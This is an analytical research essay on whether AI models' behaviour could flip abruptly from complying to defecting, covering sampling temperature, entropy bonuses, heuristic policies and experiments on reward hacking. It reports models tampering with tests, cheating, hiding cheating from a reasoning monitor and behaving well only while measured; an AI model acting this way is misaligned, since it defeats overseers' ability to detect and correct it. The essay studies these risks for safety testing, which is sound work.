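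Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five models had got them wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs one time in thirty may still make the same choice whenever it has to comply or defect. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models made significant progress on the test over the preceding six months, so this source of variation is probably shrinking.

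### Who can set the temperature

Users of the strongest reasoning models mostly cannot change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Some values cause an error. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same restriction and rejects any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that gives developers one interface to many companies' models.

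OpenAI's GPT-5 models have similar limits. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that a request for a temperature of 0.1 was rejected because only the default of 1 is allowed. A contributor to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, found that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none". The Chinese developer Moonshot fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6 on its own service.

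Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly advises keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may make the model loop or reason less well. Some later Gemini models ignore the temperature setting.

These limits stop ordinary users from turning a fairly random model into an argmax policy by setting T to zero, and outside testers from raising T to look for rare behaviour. Developers can still do both with their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware.

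Users who want more consistent decisions can also run the model many times and follow the majority. If each run defects with a probability of 60%, the majority of 15 runs defects 79% of the time and the majority of 101 runs about 98%. With a smoothing strength of 0.05, a vote among 101 runs narrows the transition from 0.11 to about 0.013. The vote counts decisions, whereas greedy decoding compares tokens, so in the example with one token at 40% and three at 20% each, the vote settles on defecting. A product built on such votes could switch abruptly even though each run of the model is quite random.

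### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Setting T to zero may still not give identical outputs. Cohere's help page *Temperature* states that a temperature of 0 always yields the same output. But the developer guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it never guaranteed this for its own models.

One cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server that processes many people's requests together may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the logits.

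These errors affect greedy decoding most. Suppose they shift the difference between the top two logits by up to 0.01. If the logits are closer than that, greedy decoding may pick either token, and the rest of the text can then diverge. At T = 1, the same error changes each token's probability in a two-way choice by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

Rounding therefore smooths the policy very slightly. In the comply-or-defect example with a smoothing strength of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the logits corresponds to a change of 0.00025 in p. Errors of this size would spread a greedy policy's switch over about a twentieth of a percentage point of p, which is far too little to make the switch gradual.

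Sampling at higher temperatures is reproducible only within limits. Developers who use Cohere's models can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that consecutive requests return the same tokens. But the company warns that updates to a model may invalidate the seed, so a tester who finds a rare harmful run might not be able to reproduce it a few months later.

### Noise changes which plans are worth trying

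In a long task, the model's own randomness affects whether a plan succeeds, so the value of each option is no longer independent of the sampling, as it has been so far. A plan of 100 exact steps works 37% of the time if the model slips on 1% of the steps, and 90% of the time if it slips on 0.1%.

Suppose defecting is a plan of this kind, worth 2 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise, while complying is worth 1 even with some errors. Defecting is then worth 0.73 on average at the higher error rate and 1.81 at the lower one. It becomes the better option when the error rate falls below 0.69%, even if the model has learned nothing new about the world. If errors reduced the value of complying in the same proportion, the error rate would not change which option is better.

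Premises 1 and 4 of the flip argument are therefore connected. Training that removes randomness can carry a fragile option past its crossing point and also make the switch there more abrupt. But it also makes the model less likely ever to try the plan, which is the lock-in problem again. Training will detect that the plan has become worthwhile if the routine steps lose their randomness first, while the model still sometimes starts the plan, but it may never detect this if the decision to start loses its randomness first.

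Lowering the temperature of a finished model, by contrast, makes slips rarer without changing the weights. For a step with two possible tokens, T = 0.5 cuts a 1% chance of a slip to about 0.01%, and the 100-step plan then works 99% of the time. This changes which option is best. But the model's tendency to start the plan still reflects what was rewarded in training, unless the model can tell from its input or its own record that it now makes fewer mistakes.

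Robotics research supports the idea that randomness steers agents away from plans that require precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, by Zhang, Chang and Gao, gives a toy example with two paths. On the first, the agent must choose its next action from a narrow band, a tenth of the full range. Its reward is 1 if it succeeds and −20 if it misses. On the second, its reward is −1 whatever it does. An agent that maximises reward alone favours the first path and acts precisely. An agent that also earns an entropy bonus can favour the second, where acting at random doesn't reduce its reward. With these rewards, it switches to the second path when the smoothing strength passes about 0.87.

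When a task has several steps, an entropy bonus can move the crossing point as well as smooth the switch, because the agent also collects bonuses for its later randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a chosen situation, they can add states to a task so that the best policy under the entropy bonus has any action probabilities they like, while the reward-maximising policy stays the same.

An entropy bonus is still not a safety measure, because it favours situations in which many different actions do equally well, whoever benefits. A policy might have more such actions when it acts without a supervisor than when it follows exact instructions under close supervision, in which case the bonus would favour acting without a supervisor.

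The practical tests used a simulated quadrotor and vehicle, which both need precise control. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that rewards entropy, failed on tasks where PPO succeeded. Since the two algorithms differ in other ways, Zhang and colleagues also trained two value estimates within Soft Actor-Critic, one with the entropy bonus and one without. The estimate with the bonus made worse actions look attractive. A version that switched adaptively between the two estimates did better on these tasks. The smoothing from the bonus helped on other tasks, including one with a simulated hopping robot. All of these tasks involve continuous movements, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in language models.

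However, capable agents can recover from their mistakes. If a model slips on 1% of steps but repairs 95% of the slips, only 0.05% of steps do lasting damage, and the 100-step plan works 95% of the time. In the example, repairing 31% of the slips is enough to make defecting the better option. A model that gets better at correcting itself could therefore reach the crossing point with its entropy unchanged, so keeping a model random would protect against fragile plans only for a while.

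There is some reason to expect models that stay random to recover from errors. When Luo and colleagues kept entropy at a target level during training, the models' answers grew longer and contained more words associated with reflection. These changes are consistent with more checking, but they don't show how many errors the models repaired.

A model can fix a typing error in a program it has not yet run, but it cannot take back a message that its supervisor has read. Plans that depend on concealment contain many steps at which a slip cannot be undone. Noise may therefore continue to discourage a model from deceiving people after it has stopped discouraging other long and difficult tasks, at least while people are watching closely enough to notice the slips.

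### What testers can find by sampling

A test of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of showing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the chance is 0.1%. Testers would need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A widely used model can easily exceed that many runs in ordinary use, so the first person to see the behaviour may well be a user.

Raising the temperature makes rare options much easier to detect. In a two-way choice, T = 2 raises a probability of one in a million to one in a thousand, which gives the 1,000 runs a 63% chance of sampling the rare option at least once. A higher temperature also gives earlier warning of a flip. In the earlier example with a smoothing strength of 0.005, sampling at T = 2 lengthens the warning from about one month to about two.

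A drawback of raising the temperature is that it affects every token in the response. If the model chooses one token with 99.9% probability at T = 1, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally, the first token's probability drops to about 9% at T = 2, because each of the many others gains a little. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, but the text can still turn to nonsense long before the model reaches an interesting decision. In a multi-step plan, the noise that makes the model more likely to start the plan also makes it more likely to fail at it, so testers should count attempts as well as successes.

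Developers can limit the damage from a higher temperature by raising it only at the token that determines the behaviour, if they know which token that is. They can also write a response that takes the shortcut and calculate the probability the model assigns to that exact text, without sampling. This works even when the probability is one in a billion, but it covers only the wording they thought of.

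Finding an option by raising the temperature does not show that the model would come to prefer it. A higher temperature brings out both suppressed strategies that are close to succeeding and plain noise, and a one-in-a-million response may be either. To tell them apart, testers have to change the situation, for example by offering a tool that makes the strategy work, and see whether the response becomes more likely.

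Varying the situation is often a better way to search than repeating the same input. Suppose a scenario has 1,000 versions, and the model defects half the time in one of them and never in the others. A tester who picks one version at random and runs it 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a defection. Running each version once gives a 50% chance, and running each twice gives 75%. If the model defects equally often in every version, spreading the runs across versions works just as well as repeating one. For a nearly deterministic policy, repeating the same input is mostly a waste because the later runs will nearly always end in the same decision as the first.

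Evidence from maths problems suggests that rare failures cluster in this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in templates of school problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each version. In three cases, one value of one variable appeared in 81% to 86% of the failures. For instance, one model repeatedly failed when the problem said that two sevenths of some golf balls were blue.

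Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million runs if testers choose versions at random. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by searching for the bad inputs. Their program samples some versions, notes which values occur in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. It then gives less weight to failures that the search over-sampled, so the final estimate still applies to the original mix of versions. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. For one model and template, the reduction grew from about 4-fold to 16-fold when they raised the number of votes per answer from 4 to 16. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves the ones that depend on the input, so this kind of search should work best on policies with little randomness left.

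However, the search needs a failure to start from. If a round produces none, the program samples the same way again. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that had too few failures to measure. A harmful option that a model has almost stopped taking could present the same difficulty. Developers might raise the temperature to get the first few examples, then search for inputs that produce the same behaviour at the normal setting. Even then, the search covers only the variables written into the template. If the template varies only names and sums of money, the search will not reveal that a model defects when it gets a new tool.

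## Policies made of heuristics instead of maximisation

The discussion so far assumes that the policy responds to the values of its actions, if sometimes slowly or with some randomness. A trained network might instead follow many learned heuristics, each triggered by some feature of the situation, without ever computing which action is worth most. Nothing would then tie its behaviour to the crossing point, and premise 3 of the flip argument, that behaviour follows the values, would fail.

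### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner argues for a view of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that policy gradient methods such as PPO don't generally produce such agents. Reward changes the policy during training, but the trained policy need not aim at reward.

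In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button when an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". The AI may later learn that the button causes these updates. But it earned its rewards through decisions about rubbish, so training has not given it a habit of pursuing the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, its training record fits an agent that seeks reward, one that seeks goals and one that seeks red things.

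The essay contrasts policy gradients with value iteration, which stores a value for every situation and passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. With enough passes, the agent will head towards a large reward anywhere in the world. But this is guaranteed only if the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the commenter gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models that cheat to pass tests may not support this view, because a model that hard-codes the expected answers might do the same where no reward follows. Turner's essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already read about reward, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward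 from the start.

I don't think the flip argument depends on who is right. A policy that aims only to pass tests can still compare honest work with cheating, and switch when cheating becomes more likely to pass. Premise 3 requires the policy to compare its options by some measure, which need not be reward. A policy that makes no comparison would damage the argument more.

In comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner expects an AI to avoid the problem of overrated plans described earlier if it values its goal directly, instead of a grader's rating, and doesn't search all plans with argmax. That wouldn't be enough to make the AI safe, since Turner concedes that such an agent with bad values would kill people. The AI would also judge for itself which plans count as exploits, and might accept some that its developers would reject. Avoiding a search through all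 plans also doesn't rule out abrupt flips in behaviour, since comparing two plans is enough for one to happen.

### Habits and crossing points

Suppose training has left Link, the agent in the shopkeeper game, with the habits of carrying crystals to the hole and picking up any heart in reach. Neither habit depends on the chance that the bow kills. When that chance rises above two thirds, attacking becomes the better option, but Link keeps working. This differs from lock-in, where training fails to find the better action, because here the finished policy doesn't use the information that makes another action better.

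Habits can also change behaviour when the actions' values don't justify a change. If every bow that glowed in training killed reliably, Link might have learned to shoot whenever the bow glows. He would then attack with a glowing bow that kills only 30% of the time, even though the attack loses points on average. The change is as sharp as any argmax switch, since the bow either glows or doesn't. It also comes without warning, whereas before an argmax switch the gap between the actions' values has to close.

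A policy made of heuristics changes its behaviour more gradually when the heuristics have similar amounts of influence. Suppose a policy's log-odds of defecting start at −5, and ten cues can appear. In one policy, ten heuristics each add 1 when their cue appears. In another, a single heuristic adds 10 when the third cue appears, and the other cues have no effect.

| Cues present | Ten equal heuristics | One dominant heuristic |
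|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 88% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The first policy changes smoothly only if the cues arrive one at a time. A message that the supervisor has left for good might trigger all ten cues at once, and the probability of defecting would then jump from 0.7% to 99.3% under this policy too.

A heuristic that works as a veto can hide a build-up of cues favouring defection. If a rule against harming people subtracts 20 from the log-odds of defection, the policy defects about three times in ten million even with all ten cues present. If the rule fails to trigger, perhaps because the prompt describes the victim in unfamiliar terms, the probability jumps to 99.3%.

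### Cues in real models

Some language models do switch sharply, but at points far from where their options are equal in value. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which the player picks Top or Bottom while an opponent picks Left or Right. In one version, Top pays $100 times a multiplier k against Left and $100 against Right, while Bottom pays $100 against Left and $200 against Right. If the opponent chooses at random, Bottom is worth $150 on average, and Top is worth $150 at k = 2, $250 at k = 4 and $450 at k = 8.

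When Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had to answer without reasoning first, its choice depended heavily on the order of the options. With Top listed second, it never chose Top at k = 2 or k = 4. At k = 8 it chose Top in all 40 replies for four of the six letters Foster used as labels, and in 90% for a fifth. When Top was called "F", it chose Top in only 17.5%. The payoffs changed its behaviour only well past the crossing point, and the size of the change depended on an arbitrary letter.

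In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models could score the most points only by accepting a stated penalty of pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ mostly gave up the points once the prompt described severe enough pain. But when the penalty was "excruciating" pain, Command R+ went back to maximising points, which a model that consistently weighed pain against points would not do.

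*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested how a fellow agent's messages affect cheating. Among DeepSeek agents, 78% cheated when the fellow agent stayed silent, 98% after it sent a message in favour of cheating, and 45% after it sent an honest one. The two Claude models never cheated, though more than 90% of their agents read the message in favour of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always cheated, whatever the message.

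The models that didn't react might still have the same heuristic as DeepSeek. The message in favour of cheating raised DeepSeek's log-odds of cheating by about 2.8. The same shift would raise a model's cheating rate from one in a million to about one in 60,000, which no experiment of ordinary size would detect.

High-stakes cues do not always change behaviour the most. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated, whereas a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. A cue suggesting a "guardian", the criminologists' term for someone whose presence deters offences, lowered cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. These comparisons were exploratory, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

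A cue can also keep affecting behaviour after it has disappeared from the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents a second problem with an empty record of earlier submissions. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore depended mostly on what was in the conversation. These changes in cheating show that the same weights can produce very different behaviour after a small change in context, though none is a full flip from almost never cheating to almost always cheating.

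### The Hot Mess study

If models maximised something consistently, one might expect their failures to be consistent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent failures are by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variance.

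They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about a model's own attitudes towards AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took.

Longer reasoning might just reflect harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer answers were still much less consistent than the shorter ones, although about as many were correct. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models.

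The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the abstract stressed the cases where larger models were less coherent. He pointed out that for the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. One of the study's authors replied in the comments that the relationship with size is complex, but the relationship with length is extremely robust. The author also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

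In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they could move towards it consistently. RobertM objects that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence about AIs that can reach a target but aim at the wrong one.

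I think the best argument for taking the study as evidence against consistent maximisation comes from a commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. A system that is generally good at achieving things but has the wrong objective should be able to identify which action serves that objective, so it should fail the same way each time. Failures that vary are therefore evidence that the model is not such a system, though the commenter considers this evidence extremely weak.

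The evidence is weaker still for behavioural flips, because a softmax maximiser also makes scattered errors before its crossing point. Hägele and colleagues got similar results with several versions of their measure, including one based on squared differences. In a choice between one right and one wrong answer, that version of error-incoherence equals the probability of the right answer. If complying is right, a softmax policy that complies 99% of the time has an incoherence of 99%, which falls to 1% after a flip to 99% defection. High incoherence is thus compatible with a policy that follows values closely and is about to switch.

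A deterministic policy can also score as incoherent. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each sample's prompt contained a different random set of worked examples. An argmax policy that reacted to those examples would give different answers to the same question, and the difference would count as variance in the study. Part of the measured incoherence could therefore come from sharp switches triggered by cues in the prompt.

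The method also needs a known right answer, which excludes most situations where an AI might pursue a plan of its own. RobertM adds that a deceptive AI would behave well while people were measuring it, so its few errors could look like harmless random variation. The models also date from 2025 and could not do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The best models now do such tasks routinely, which at least shows that long sequences of actions no longer have to end in failure.

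Combining several answers reduces the scatter, as the majority votes described earlier do. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

### Reasoning that compares options

A model can sample every word at random and still decide like an argmax policy. It might word its reasoning differently in each run, but list the same two options, calculate the same expected values and pick the option with the larger one.

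The switch is sharper when the model estimates the values more accurately. In the earlier choice, complying is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2 with probability p. Suppose the model's estimate of the value gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model always takes the option it estimates to be better. The probability of defecting then rises from 10% to 90% as p increases by about 0.26. If the standard deviation falls to 0.02, the same rise takes an increase of only about 0.026. A more capable model could therefore switch more sharply than its predecessor even if both have the same policy entropy.

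An error that is the same in every run changes the probability at which behaviour flips, but the flip stays just as abrupt. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models overestimated the probability of likely events, and did so more than people. If the payoff for success is 1.25 instead of 2, the crossing point is at p = 0.8. A model that treats a 75% chance as if it were 80% would start defecting at p = 0.75.

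Foster ran the three open-weight models with and without reasoning, using the same weights, so the experiment shows what reasoning changes. Without reasoning, labels and order strongly affected choices. For instance, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was called "Z" than when it was called "W". With reasoning, all six models followed their own payoffs, and at k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

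At k = 2, where the options were tied, the reasoning models almost always chose whichever came first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. A softmax policy would have chosen each option about half the time. Swapping the order was enough to change how often these models chose a given option from almost never to almost always, which is a behavioural flip, though a harmless one. So the models still used heuristics, but mainly when the payoffs didn't favour either option.

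In this game a good player should be unpredictable, since an opponent can exploit a fixed choice. Critics of the Hot Mess study had pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random, so variance doesn't necessarily indicate confusion. Foster's models could often calculate the right random strategy. All 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read included the correct mixture of Top and Bottom, but then gave arguments for a single choice.

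Telling a model to be random doesn't help much either. Foster asked the models to pick one option with a stated probability between 1% and 99%. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely option in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960. The models therefore almost never chose an option they were told to pick one third of the time, and almost always chose one they were told to pick two thirds of the time.

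A random-number tool fixed this, bringing all six models close to the stated probabilities. In the game, however, using it was optional. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where it would have had to give up the option that looked better. A developer who wanted gradual transitions would therefore probably have to require the tool.

### How steeply choices follow payoffs

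Reasoning models also follow stated payoffs closely in simple gambles with no opponent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the best-known models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. The reasoning models' choices also changed little with the order of the options or with whether the prompt described gains or losses.

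In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. The table shows how often the models gambled.

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 (range) | 94.3% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10.0% |
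| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure amount, so they switched only once the other option was worth slightly more. Llama 4 Maverick hardly responded to the payoffs, which shows that following expected value closely is common but not universal.

These figures combine trials with small and large value gaps, so they don't show how narrow the switch is. To measure that, experimenters would have to vary the payoff in small steps around the crossing point. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) presents a statistical method for estimating steepness from choices and tries it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate depends on the assumed scale of the utilities, because doubling every value gap and halving the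 steepness predicts the same choices. Helzner also stresses that the method measures only behaviour. A large enough set of heuristics could match an expected-value calculation on every gamble tested and still differ from it on an untested one.

Sampling temperature changes steepness less than the two-option formula predicts. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) measured how one language model's decisions changed as the evidence for an option grew. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the fitted steepness from 8.93 to 13.25, whereas the formula predicts that it would double. Some of the variation in decisions presumably came from something other than the token that states the decision, such as differences between the cases.

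The earlier calculation showed that larger stakes should make a softmax switch steeper. But in Foster's game, raising every prize tenfold changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. The models' choices seem to have depended on the relative sizes of the prizes rather than the dollar amounts. However, the money was imaginary, and many choices were already so one-sided that they could hardly become more so.

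Choices are often less steep when a model has to estimate the payoffs from experience. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. On their fitted scale, capped at 1,000, the steepness of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices between gains fell from 815 to 147. For a small Qwen model trained on mathematics, it fell from 1,000 to 7. GPT-5.1 stayed close to the ideal agent with both kinds of prompt. Noisier estimates of value would produce the drops in steepness, though a short list can also make the worse option look better. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles and advise against reading the fitted numbers as precise.

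Near-deterministic choice can also go with slow learning. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The fitted steepness of their choice rule was at the top of the permitted range, but they updated their estimates slowly, so early luck kept them on one option. For example, a model might value option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, and move its estimate 5% of the way towards each new result. If A's true average drops to 0.4, the model needs about 14 more tries of A before it prefers B. It would then switch abruptly, without any change in its weights.

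Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of these steep choices. Ge and colleagues examined the open Olmo 3 models after each stage of training and found no systematic effect from reinforcement learning. They suggest that the reasoning models diverged from the conversational ones mainly in the earlier stage, when the models learned from worked examples. If so, keeping policy entropy high during reinforcement learning would not by itself make such a model's decisions gradual.

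## Experiments in which behaviour changed abruptly

Researchers have reported sudden changes of behaviour in traffic simulators, in coding agents and in an AI that attacked a real software project. How much we can learn about the flip argument from each report depends on what changed (the input, the training or the model itself), how small the steps were, and whether anyone measured or varied the policy's randomness. If the rate of a behaviour rises from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring measurements, we can't tell whether it climbed smoothly or jumped. If every policy in an experiment is about equally random, the experiment can't show that a loss of randomness caused a sudden change.

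### Larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden changes as agents became more capable. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies for the true objective in four simulated environments (road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). The sizes of the agents' networks differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and with four of those five, performance on it dropped suddenly at some network size.

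In one traffic case, the true objective was a short average commute, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stays put, it never arrives, but the other 19 drive at 22 metres per second and the average speed across all 20 cars rises to 20.9.

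Stopping a car takes hardly any skill, so blocking probably didn't become the better option because the network was larger. Blocking may well have earned more reward at every size, with only the larger networks learning it. The change would then come from which policy training finds, as when Zhao and colleagues saw model size affect which style of answer prevailed. It also lies on the generation axis, because Pan and colleagues trained each network separately, so no single agent switched from merging to blocking as it grew.

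The network sizes were probably too far apart to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. For a related test, Pan and colleagues collected 10 to 23 policies per case. If these were spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, neighbouring networks would differ by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2. At that spacing, a rise in the chance of blocking from 10% to 90% while the network doubled in size would look like a jump. A gradual change also can't be seen in the collection, because the author who labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic left out the ambiguous ones. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which seems more like a difference of degree.

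Pan and colleagues varied network size, training length, action precision and observation quality, but not the policy's randomness. The only harmful proxy reward that didn't produce a sudden change was in insulin dosing, the only environment where they used Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards randomness (entropy) in the policy. That fits the idea that randomness smooths transitions. But insulin doses are continuous, so even a deterministic policy could have changed gradually there. Acceleration in the driving environment is also continuous, but merging halfway is useless, so the value plausibly has two separate peaks, one for merging and one for not merging.

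Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted, smaller network. In the COVID case, the average difference over a run ranked a harmful policy above an acceptable one 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the largest and smallest differences did so 88.1% of the time. The policies probably differed most at a few steps, which the average hid, much as average token entropy can hide one uncertain choice.

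### Small changes to a reward

Xu went beyond the theorems about jumps in optimal policies and trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each group had its own reward model. The second version differed from the first only in using a slightly modified safety reward model. The third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes caused large shifts in scores on tests of safety and values that differed from the training prompts.

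Leaving out the ambiguous prompts is a clever test because the rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness may conflict on them, so the options are probably close in value. A jump should be easiest to trigger near such a tie. But leaving out prompts also changes which examples the model sees together, and therefore all the later updates, even if the best policy stays the same.

Xu describes one training run per version and concedes that random sampling during training commonly makes repeated runs differ. Several more runs of the first version would show how much the scores vary by chance. Without them, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that variation. Xu did get comparable training curves and final performance from two software frameworks, which is some evidence against pure noise.

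Even if the effect was real, it need not have been a jump. The runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. If the penalty worked as intended, the probability of choosing one of two options would go from 10% to 90% when the gap in value between them changed by about 0.0044. A "slight" modification to a reward model could easily change the gap by more than that, though Xu doesn't say how large the modification was. To tell a jump from a steep but continuous change, an experimenter would have to vary the safety reward in many small steps, with several runs at each.

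Another of Xu's examples comes from Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a model to control the length of its reasoning by deducting 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below the requested length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore reduces the reward by 0.3, which is large when a correct answer adds 1. Xu presents the result as a deliberately engineered shift in policy, but it doesn't show that a tiny change in reward had a large effect. The trained model also adjusted its length to whatever the prompt requested, so its behaviour varied gradually with the input.

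### Reward hacking during training

Large changes during training need not be sudden. Xu discusses coding runs from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI's o3-mini could pass by tampering with the tests. With a weak grader that checked only whether the tests passed, attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%, and according to Xu the model learned to cheat gradually. With a grader that penalised tampering, the model learned not to cheat. The experiment compared only these two graders, so it shows little about how behaviour would change with the reward.

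In a related experiment by Baker and colleagues, the reward also penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less, but it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it tampered with the tests, and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu reads this as an abrupt shift from open to hidden cheating, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown. A gradual shift could have ended in the same place, so the result doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

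*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports much finer measurements, from 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems that contained a loophole. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and covered 33 training recipes and more than 75,000 steps. Each step had about 260 answers on average, enough to estimate the hacking rate at that step to within roughly 3 percentage points.

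Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half the answers exploit the loophole. A slow climb and a jump can have the same onset, so the onset doesn't show how steep the change was. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. Some of them took substantially longer, while other models hacked very little at first and then rapidly began to hack more.

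The same starting model also began hacking at very different times depending on the training recipe. Generating more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier, as expected if a rare exploit must appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues found a better order for the same set of problems, which let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

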